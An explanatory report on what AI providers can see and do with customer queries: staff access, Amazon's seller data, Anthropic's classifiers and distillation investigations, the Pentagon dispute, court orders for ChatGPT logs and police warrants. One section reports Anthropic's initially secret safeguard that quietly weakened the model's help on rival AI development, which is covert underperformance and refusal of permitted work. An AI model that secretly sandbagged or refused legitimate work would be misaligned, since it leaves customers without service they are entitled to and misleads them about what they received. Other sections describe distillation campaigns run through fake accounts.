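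If a provider both audited accesses and notified customers of them, it could estimate how many improper accesses it was missing by comparing the cases found each way. Suppose audits found 20 improper accesses, customers reported 15, and ten were on both lists. The audits would have caught two thirds of the cases customers reported. If they also caught two thirds of all cases, the total would be about 30. The two lists together contain 25 cases, so the provider would estimate that it had missed about five. The estimate would be too low if some employees knew how to avoid both the auditor and the notices.

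## Do providers use what they see for their own ends?

A provider that studies customers' queries to help its own business may be following rules it wrote itself, unlike an employee who breaks company rules by looking up a former partner's chats. The provider's access logs may therefore show nothing improper. A provider could gain by learning what customers are building, spotting and hindering rivals, protecting its revenue, or threatening to cut a customer off.

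The evidence that providers use what they see for their own ends is uneven. Anthropic openly restricts work on rival models, has traced rival labs through their traffic, and has cut off competitors' access. There is no public evidence that a frontier AI provider has read business customers' queries to copy their products.

### Learning what customers are building

Providers' best-known promise, not to train on business data, doesn't rule out other uses. A product manager could read a hundred prompts, see that customers struggle to match invoices to payments, and build a feature to help them without training anything. By 2025, OpenAI's business terms were stricter and allowed it to use customers' content only to run the service, obey the law and enforce its rules. Anthropic says it uses the records kept under its June 2026 rule only for safety.

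These promises cover content but not usage figures. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned in January 2024 that a provider might use those figures to infer a customer's size and growth.

Providers also study content in aggregate. In September 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of about a million exchanges from its business API. Roughly 44% concerned computing and mathematical tasks. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it was measuring the market for one of its own products. But publishing the figure also gave it to rivals, and Anthropic could have guessed much of it from coding companies' bills.

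Some of this research comes closer to product design. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic studied the model's apparent emotions by running Clio, its tool for summarising conversations in groups, on 40,000 Claude Code conversations for each model it compared. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), about 1.4% of sessions showed negative emotion, mainly because Claude acted without permission, had repeated technical failures or produced poor output. A product team would also want to know these causes. Nothing suggests that this research broke a promise, but a rule limiting data to one purpose also has to cover findings drawn from the data.

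### Amazon and its sellers' data

Amazon's marketplace is the best-documented case of a company using its customers' business data to compete with them. Amazon sells its own goods on its site alongside those of independent sellers. In July 2019, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation into Amazon's use of those sellers' data.

In its preliminary findings of November 2020, the Commission said that Amazon's retail staff had access to large amounts of sellers' private data, including orders, revenue and visits to each offer, and that the data also fed automated systems that helped Amazon decide what to sell and at what price. The Commission was concerned that Amazon could concentrate on products that sellers had already shown to be popular, and so avoid much of the usual risk of retailing.

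Amazon had a policy against using individual sellers' data to develop its own-brand products. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2020, after interviewing more than 20 former employees, that some staff got around it by asking analysts for reports or by looking at "aggregate" figures for products with only one significant seller. One such product was a car-boot organiser from Fortem, a four-person company in Brooklyn. Amazon employees had studied its sales before Amazon introduced similar organisers of its own. Amazon said such use would break its policy and opened an internal investigation.

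In December 2022 the Commission accepted commitments from Amazon that ended the case without a fine or a finding that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon agreed not to use sellers' non-public data in its competing retail business, including for its own-brand goods. The ban covers both individual and aggregate data, and it applies to automated systems as well as employees. An independent trustee monitors compliance. If Amazon breaks the commitments, most of which last five years, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual revenue without having to prove a breach of competition law.

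AI usage research could have the same weakness as Amazon's aggregate figures. If one company sends most of the queries about dental insurance claims, a chart of those queries largely shows that company's business. Clio's minimum group size helps, but a provider can count requests and revenue without using Clio.

### Customers who are also competitors

Companies that both buy from a provider and compete with it have the most reason to worry. Cognition, whose coding agents compete with Claude Code, welcomed Anthropic's plan to leave records with customers, but that isn't evidence that Anthropic had misused anything.

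The known disputes have been about access. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, Wired reported. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and that its terms barred customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard practice. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests. It didn't explain how it had learned what OpenAI's staff were doing, and it might have worked this out from account names alone.

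Two months earlier, Anthropic had sharply cut Windsurf's access to Claude. Windsurf, a coding company, said it got less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also cited a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic could have made that decision from the news, without looking at any queries.

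### Limits on building rival models with Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic went further and began to look for rivals' work in the queries. Fable 5's classifiers screen for dangerous requests, distillation, and work that could speed up frontier AI development. The AI development classifier targets a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips, building the software that spreads training across many machines, and preparing a new model's initial training.

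At first, Anthropic didn't notify users when this classifier flagged a request. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original system card, which said that Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less useful by changing the prompt, "steering" the model's internal calculations, or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

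That could still be a large share of an affected customer's work. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would get deliberately weaker help. If they sent ten times the average, the share would be about 3%.

Researchers protested, and the next day Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It had kept the safeguard secret because people can probe a visible one by rewording a request until it gets through. To resist probing, Anthropic has to use a broader classifier, which also catches more harmless requests. thezvi accepts this reasoning but thinks the secrecy was a serious mistake, because anyone who got a strange answer about machine learning could suspect sabotage. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. The programmer and blogger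 Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

Users of Claude's apps now see a notice when Fable passes such a request to a less capable model, currently Opus 5. Developers using the API get a refusal labelled "frontier_llm" (LLM stands for large language model) unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic charges for these refused requests, even when the model has written nothing, to discourage people from testing its safeguards at scale. The company says false alarms are rare in this category, though harmless machine-learning work can cause them.

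The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. Anthropic can do all this without storing queries, so zero data retention wouldn't prevent it.

Anthropic cites safety, national security and its contract terms as reasons for the measures. In the system card, it worries about speeding up developers who may lack safeguards like its own. Its spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company also wants to protect the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them. Its terms already ban using Claude to build competing models. A later section of the system card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards", and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* defines the category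 as help with "competing AI models".

Anthropic's published rules mention no exemption for rivals whose safeguards are as good as its own, though it could offer one if safety were its only aim. But Anthropic usually passes these requests to an older model, when a company that cared only about competition might have blocked them on all its models.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, proposed almost the opposite of Anthropic's rule. He argued that if the danger is that AI will speed up its own development, the leading lab should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else use it. Anthropic's rule makes sense as a safety measure only if Anthropic is a safer developer than the rivals it slows down, and Anthropic can't judge that impartially.

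### Distillation by Alibaba

Anthropic has a more obvious grievance when a rival trains a model on Claude's answers. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). In June it accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of collecting more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

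By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the largest such campaign it had measured. The operators added the same instruction to every request, making Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Alibaba then used the transcripts to train its Qwen models. The exchanges came through fake accounts, and when Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group.

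At its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A busy coding agent might send that many, so volume alone wouldn't prove distillation. It would be much stronger evidence if thousands of accounts sent the same unusual instruction, but a provider has to read the content of the requests to find it.

Anthropic uses both kinds of information. It searches metadata for networks of resellers and runs classifiers that recognise attempts to extract Claude's abilities. It tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts before it acts, because banning them one at a time achieves little. It can also ask customers it suspects to prove their identity, and it now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training.

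The security argument is that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained on its answers. In Anthropic's own research, such a model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers contained little about those subjects. Anthropic also has an equally clear commercial interest. In June, it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and the same month Osmonbekov (2026) described distillation in Fortune as a cheaper way for Alibaba to close an already narrowing gap. Investors will pay less for a lead that a rival can copy cheaply. Both reasons support the same measures, so we can't tell from the measures which one mattered more to Anthropic.

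Anthropic also learned a lot about its rivals from the investigations. It found that Alibaba used Claude in research on model architecture and that Zhipu used Claude to score and filter training data. It inferred that Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of one model to gather conversations for distillation.

Some of the information belonged to the rivals' customers. Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and displayed Claude's answers as its own model's. One user's requests exposed internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies. DeepSeek did the same with its customers' requests, and Anthropic saw in them the full specifications and strategic objectives of another company's main AI programme. While looking for distillation, Anthropic's team evidently came across documents that a competitor would especially want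 to read. Anthropic didn't ask for this material, and nothing published suggests that the company used it in its own products.

### Microsoft's search of a blogger's Hotmail account

Microsoft faced a similar conflict of interest when it suspected that a user of its email service had received stolen Microsoft software. In 2012 a French blogger obtained unreleased Windows 8 code and tools related to the system that checks whether a copy of Windows is genuine. The blogger sent some of the code to an outsider to confirm it was authentic, and the outsider told Microsoft.

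The blogger used Hotmail, so Microsoft's investigators already had access to the evidence. With approval from the company's own lawyers, they searched the account and found messages from Alex Kibkalo, a Microsoft employee. Kibkalo later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, and a court sentenced him to three months in prison.

Microsoft's terms allowed it to access customers' accounts to protect its property, and US law lets an email provider look at messages stored on its own system. Few people knew about the search until prosecutors' court papers became public in March 2014. For much of the time between the search and that disclosure, Microsoft ran advertisements criticising Google for scanning Gmail messages.

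Microsoft first responded by defending the search, arguing that it couldn't get a court order to search its own servers, and by adding some checks. It said that in future, lawyers outside the investigating team would decide whether the evidence would justify a court order if one were available, and a former federal judge would then review the case. It also promised to publish the number of such searches.

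Critics pointed out that Microsoft would still be choosing and paying the judge. Eight days later Brad Smith, its general counsel, announced that Microsoft would no longer inspect customers' private content in such cases. If it suspected someone of using its services to trade in property stolen from Microsoft, it would refer the matter to the police.

AI providers could adopt part of this policy. Anthropic can't wait for the police while a rival collects 3 million answers a day, so it needs to block traffic and close accounts itself. Once it has stopped the traffic, it has less need to decide alone how much of a competitor's documents its staff may read. An outside lawyer could approve any further reading and keep the documents from anyone who works on Anthropic's products.

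### The Pentagon's fear of its supplier

A customer may fear a supplier's control over a product even when the supplier can't see how the customer uses it. The US Department of Defense had used Claude through partner companies. In late 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late February and early March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

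In the department's four-page written case, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would depend on a black box controlled by a hostile company.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence for such a power over models already in use in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The technical facts came from Anthropic's own statements, but the government didn't dispute them and backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door. The table compares the ordinary service with Claude Gov, the version for national security users.

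| What Anthropic can do | Ordinary Claude service | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Read prompts | Technically yes, within its own access rules | No |
| See the classifiers' risk scores | Yes | No; the system records them, but Anthropic can't reach them |
| Block a request as it arrives | Yes | No |
| Change or shut down a model in use | Yes | No |
| Set rules for use | By contract, partly enforced by classifiers | By contract only |
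| Shape the next model | Yes | Yes, but the department and cloud companies test it first |

Anthropic therefore couldn't tell from Claude Gov whether the department was obeying the two restrictions, but it could hear about a use in other ways. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's role in a particular operation. Michael didn't name any step Anthropic took to stop that use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection.

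The contract gave Anthropic a different kind of power. Michael had accused the company of demanding "an approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic couldn't have enforced this technically, but a department that intended to keep its contract would have had to call.

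Judge Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

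The two rulings disagree less about the technology than their outcomes suggest. Anthropic can't access a model the department is already running, but it decides how to train the next one. The department can test a new model before accepting it, though tests may miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas had told the lawyers at the May hearing to set aside the idea of a kill switch, because the department would still have an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer stressed the prospect of "new red lines".

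All frontier models are unpredictable, as the government conceded. The argument about new restrictions is more specific to Anthropic. Thayer (2026) makes it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A customer could have that worry about any supplier with firm views, no matter how little the supplier can see.

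In this dispute the customer, not the provider, threatened to end the relationship. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost for as long as a transition took. Hegseth threatened both to ban Anthropic and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic estimated that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

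Few customers have that kind of bargaining power. A bank that uses Claude through the API doesn't run the model itself, so Anthropic can refuse its requests, replace the model or close the account. Anthropic cut OpenAI's and Windsurf's access to Claude in 2025. A bank can protect itself with a contractual notice period and a second supplier, but keeping its queries secret wouldn't stop Anthropic from cutting it off.

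### Checking that safety data stays within its purpose

An auditor would first need a precise statement of why the provider reads customer queries. Anthropic's stated purpose is safety, and its September threat report treats distillation as one of seven areas of harm, so an investigation that protects Anthropic's revenue can count as safety work. The company could settle this by publishing a list of permitted uses and stating whether they include enforcing its ban on competing models.

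The auditor could then trace who inside the company saw customers' data. A log of who opened customers' records would help, but it would miss people who read reports that analysts had prepared for them, as Amazon's staff did. The auditor would also need to know who received summaries, charts and investigators' notes. When a provider launched a product that competed with a customer's, the auditor could check whether anyone on the product team had seen material about that customer in the previous year.

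Planted information would make a good test. The auditor could open ordinary business accounts and send queries describing invented products with distinctive names. If those names later appeared in the provider's sales database or product plans, that would show the data had been used outside its intended purpose. The test would catch copied text, but not an employee who remembered an idea and described it in other words.

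The auditor could also test whether the limits on rival AI development depend on the task or the customer, by sending the same 200 machine-learning requests from an account in a competitor's name and one in a university's. If the provider blocked 60 from each account, it would be reacting to the task. If it blocked 120 of the competitor's and 30 of the university's, it would be treating competitors differently and should have to explain why.

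A provider could publish some figures without waiting for an auditor: how many organisations it restricted for work on competing models, how many of those won an appeal, and how often staff outside the safety team received material from an investigation. The trustee under Amazon's commitments could be a model for who should check these figures. That trustee is independent of Amazon and reports to a regulator that can impose a fine, whereas the outside assessors now working with Anthropic and OpenAI do so by agreement with the companies.

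## What can courts, police and governments obtain from a provider?

Even a provider that follows its own rules on staff access may have to give customers' queries to outsiders. Police, intelligence agencies and opponents in a lawsuit can demand records the provider holds, and a court can make it keep records it had promised to delete. In its copyright dispute with The New York Times, OpenAI faced both a demand for records and a court order to keep records it had promised to delete.

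### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In January 2025 the court learned that OpenAI was deleting some of these logs. On May 13, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

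The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for schools and universities, or API customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The court excluded Enterprise chats even though OpenAI held them.

If someone in Chicago deleted a chat on May 20, 2025, OpenAI would normally have erased it by June 19. Instead, OpenAI moved such chats to a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open, and it still held them in October. This didn't break its promise to delete chats within 30 days, because the promise has an exception for data that the law requires OpenAI to keep.

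OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) no longer required OpenAI to keep chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but OpenAI had to keep the rest of the data it had already saved. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains, mostly small news sites, wherever the users were.

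### Twenty million conversations for the publishers' lawyers

The publishers also wanted to read the logs. They first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). In July 2025 they asked for a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October OpenAI offered instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

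Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on November 7, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could still be relevant because OpenAI was relying on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. Wang found that three safeguards protected users well enough: the smaller sample, the removal of personal details, and a court order limiting who could see the logs and for what purpose.

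OpenAI compared its users to people whose phone calls the government had secretly recorded. Judge Stein answered that users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, so their privacy interests were weaker, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen. Stein was reviewing another judge's decision and asked only whether it was "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Another judge could therefore accept OpenAI's narrower search in a similar case.

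The sample consists of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes business plans and the API. OpenAI held these conversations in the ordinary course of business. A rule that erases deleted chats within 30 days does not protect people who never delete their chats.

OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has complied with the order. It complains that both Wang and the Times relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another lawsuit. One provider's agreement to hand over conversations can thus weaken the position of another provider's users.

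In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these conversations as "recently discovered". If OpenAI had overlooked them while litigating over its logs, an ordinary customer can't be sure that a provider knows about all the data it holds.

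In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). Their motion asks the court to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of output logs (News Plaintiffs, *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the main copyright claims need a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

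The request for sanctions gives providers a reason to keep more data. Under US court rules, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and AI companies face dozens of lawsuits. A provider that deletes data on schedule may later have to persuade a judge that it wasn't getting rid of evidence.

### What each legal demand can reach

The Times case was a civil lawsuit in which OpenAI was the defendant. Police who want one customer's records use other legal procedures, mostly under the Stored Communications Act (SCA), a 1986 law that limits when communications companies may disclose the customer data they hold.

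| Demand | Who issues or approves it | What it can generally reach |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, agency or grand jury, usually without a judge | Name, address, payment details, login times and IP addresses |
| Court order under the SCA | A judge, on specific facts suggesting the records are relevant | Other account records, such as usage logs |
| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause | Stored prompts, outputs and files |
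| Wiretap order | A judge, under a stricter test than for a warrant | Communications as they happen |
| National security letter | The FBI, without a judge | Limited information about a user's identity |
| Demand under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Usually a special court | Account records and content |
| Preservation request | An investigator, without a judge | Nothing yet, but the provider must freeze the records |
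| Civil discovery order | The judge in a lawsuit | Evidence relevant and proportionate to the case |

Preservation requests matter most when a provider deletes data quickly. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) will preserve a user's data for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks. If police send a request on day 29 of a 30-day deletion period, text that OpenAI was about to delete can be kept for six more months while they seek a warrant.

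OpenAI requires a warrant before it gives US police any content. It also tells the user before disclosing data, unless the law forbids this or the situation is exceptional, such as an emergency where notice could endanger someone. Anthropic requires valid legal process except in emergencies that threaten life or physical safety.

Private litigants can also seek records from a provider that isn't a party to their dispute. OpenAI accepts civil subpoenas that come through California courts, notifies the user where it legally can, and may object if the litigant hasn't first tried to get the material from the user (OpenAI, 2026).

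### Does the Stored Communications Act cover AI queries?

Prompts and replies probably count as the contents of electronic communications under the SCA, though the law predates chatbots by decades. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though no human reads what the person sends. Courts have also treated search terms and text typed into web forms as content. The government seems to agree, since a federal agent cited the SCA when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT records, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an older application.

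It is less certain how the SCA classifies an AI provider. The statute covers services that let people send and receive communications, and "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public. An AI provider seems to fit the second category because its model processes data, but the statute protects content held by such a service only if the provider isn't authorised to access it for purposes beyond storage and processing. Chats could fall outside that protection if the provider trains on them, and might also do so if it reads them to enforce its own rules.

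The Stored Communications Act (SCA) generally prohibits the companies it covers from giving customers' content to private litigants, or from volunteering it to police outside an emergency. If it doesn't cover an AI provider, customers have to rely on the Constitution, which restrains only the government, and on the provider's own policy. OpenAI's policy is clear, but that of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, refers more vaguely to "a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

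### The first known warrants

In October 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* (Brewster, 2025) reported the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security were trying to identify the administrator of a child abuse website. The suspect told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts, including one that asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The investigators then asked OpenAI for the account behind the prompts.

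The Holmes prompt was harmless and contained nothing for a safety classifier to flag. Police could use it only because OpenAI could find the account that sent it from a few lines of text. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* calls this a reverse search, because the police start with the words and ask who wrote them. The warrant was for just one account, but as Pfefferkorn notes, the same method could produce a list of everyone who had entered a particular prompt.

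*United States v. Hoehner* was probably not the first case of its kind. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) stresses that it is only the first known case, because other warrants may still be under seal. The FBI has since obtained a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, this time knowing whose account it wanted.

### How many requests providers receive

OpenAI's figures have risen quickly. The first row below comes from its report for late 2024, the second from its report a year later, and the third from its *Trust & transparency*.

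| Requests received by OpenAI | Account details only | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Content requests to OpenAI grew elevenfold in 18 months but remain rare for a company with more than a billion weekly users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, affecting 84 accounts, and in response to one of ten emergency requests.

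One order in the civil case gave the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations, far more text than police obtained from 84 accounts in half a year. OpenAI removed identifying details before the lawyers saw the conversations, but the police learned whose conversations they had.

Anthropic's report for the first half of 2025 lists no government requests. Its report for the second half lists two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and 20 for account details. Anthropic provided data in response to both content requests and seven of the requests for account details. It also received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts. These figures predate the June 2026 retention rule, so they can't show whether storing more data attracts more demands.

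Figures for national security requests are vaguer, because US law lets companies publish them only in ranges. OpenAI's range for late 2025 was 0 to 249 requests, and Anthropic's for 2024 was 0 to 99. Readers can rule out thousands of requests but can't tell whether either company received any.

These figures may not include demands concerning the provider's own conduct. Fortune (2026) reported that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 while investigating the safety of ChatGPT's users. Investigators in such cases could also demand users' conversations.

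### What Google's search records attracted

Search engines faced bulk demands much earlier. In 2005 the US Justice Department subpoenaed Google for every web address in its index and every search from two months. The department was defending a law meant to keep children away from online pornography, and it wanted to show that filtering software wasn't a good substitute. AOL, Yahoo and Microsoft received similar subpoenas and supplied data, but Google refused.

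In *Gonzales v. Google* (2006), the government narrowed its request to 50,000 web addresses and 5,000 searches, without users' names. The judge ordered Google to hand over the addresses but not the searches, because the searches would have added little to the addresses and disclosing them could have made users trust Google less. He also worried that the text of a search could reveal private information even without a user's name.

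A court protected 5,000 anonymous Google searches in 2006, but another released 20 million ChatGPT conversations in 2026. The main difference is that Google was not a party to the pornography case, while OpenAI is a defendant whose defence depends on how people use ChatGPT. A provider's stored queries are therefore most exposed when the provider is a defendant, which customers cannot control.

Police later began using search records to find unknown suspects. After an arson attack killed five members of a Denver family in 2020, investigators obtained a keyword warrant requiring Google to identify accounts that had searched for the house's address in the 15 days before the fire. Google found eight, which led police to three teenagers. In 2023, the Colorado Supreme Court ruled that the state constitution protects people's interest in their search history. But it allowed the evidence because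 the police had acted in good faith, and it left open whether keyword warrants are valid in general.

Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reached a less protective result in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* in December 2025. Police looking for a rapist had asked Google who searched for the victim's name or address in the week before the attack. The court upheld the conviction. Three justices, short of a majority, also said that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary internet searches.

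### Google moves location history onto phones

Geofence warrants work the same way with places. Police name an area and a time, and the company searches its records for phones that were there. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020. Pfefferkorn recalls that at one point they made up more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received.

In December 2023 Google announced that it would store location history on users' devices, encrypt any backups, and delete new entries after three months by default. Users kept the feature, but Google no longer had a central database of location history, so it could not answer geofence warrants from that data.

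AI providers can't copy this exactly, because the model still has to process the query on their machines. But customer-controlled storage has the same effect on old records. It also removes the easiest way to run a reverse search, since police would have to ask thousands of customers separately. A provider that builds software to find one pattern in everyone's stored queries has built much of what police would need for a reverse prompt warrant. OpenAI's policy requires government demands to identify the accounts at issue, and Pfefferkorn urges AI companies to start holding to such rules before reverse warrants become routine.

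### The Supreme Court's ruling in Chatrie

The geofence case that reached the Supreme Court began in May 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Google first gave police anonymised data on 19 phones that had been nearby. Police chose nine of them, examined two hours of their movements, and then asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

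On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Chatrie* that police carry out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, when they obtain location records from Google. Chatrie had opted in to location history, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", in an opinion quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Carpenter* (2018) had protected days or months of location records held by telephone companies, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). *Chatrie* extended this protection to a couple of hours of records, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026).

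The police had a warrant, so Chatrie hasn't won yet. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the court sent the case back for lower courts to decide whether the warrant was supported by probable cause and specific enough. Those are the most important questions for reverse searches, because a geofence warrant by definition covers people nobody suspects.

The holding, as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026), concerns "records about his cell phone's location". It doesn't mention chatbots, but the reasoning should help AI users, because a month of queries usually reveals more than two hours of movements and typing a question into a chatbot is now ordinary. The decision also weakens the view of the three Pennsylvania justices. It offers much less protection against a civil order like Stein's, because that order gave the records to private lawyers under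 court supervision.

### What telephone companies had to build

Governments can also require a company to make surveillance possible. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires American telephone companies to design networks that let them isolate a customer's calls and deliver them to the government under a lawful order. Congress passed the law because the FBI feared that digital switches would make wiretapping too difficult. In 2005 the FCC extended the requirement to broadband and internet telephone companies.

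CALEA, the US law that requires carriers to enable wiretaps, exempts "information services", which probably includes AI models. It doesn't require a carrier to decrypt messages unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the key. A similar law for AI could prohibit designs in which the provider can't read queries. The access it required would be a new target for intruders such as Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that reached US carriers' wiretapping systems.

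### AT&T and the National Security Agency

Customers who sued AT&T argued that its cooperation with the National Security Agency (NSA) went beyond what the law then allowed. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush authorised the NSA to collect some Americans' international communications without warrants. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, then said the company had split the light in its fibre-optic cables in San Francisco and sent a copy of the traffic to a locked room that the NSA controlled.

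Customers sued in *Hepting v. AT&T*, and in 2006 a judge refused to dismiss the case. In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which required courts to dismiss such suits if the attorney general certified that the company had received written assurances that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. The judge dismissed the case in 2009, and the customers lost their appeals.

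Supporters of the immunity argued that a company asked for help in an emergency can't check whether the president is telling the truth. Critics answered that the companies had experienced lawyers and a clear statute, and that at least one carrier, Qwest, had refused. The precedent is worrying for a bank that relies on a contract with an AI provider, because the bank could lose its right to sue after the breach. A provider that kept no readable records would have less to hand over, but it could still copy queries as it processed them, much as AT&T copied live traffic.

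### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A provider sometimes has to decide whether to report a user to the police when they haven't asked for anything. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. According to The Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed the case, and some wanted to tell Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it. On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school.

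OpenAI said its rule was to alert police only when there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and that it had found no such risk in these chats. It contacted the police after the shooting. It also discovered that the user had opened a second ChatGPT account after the first was banned.

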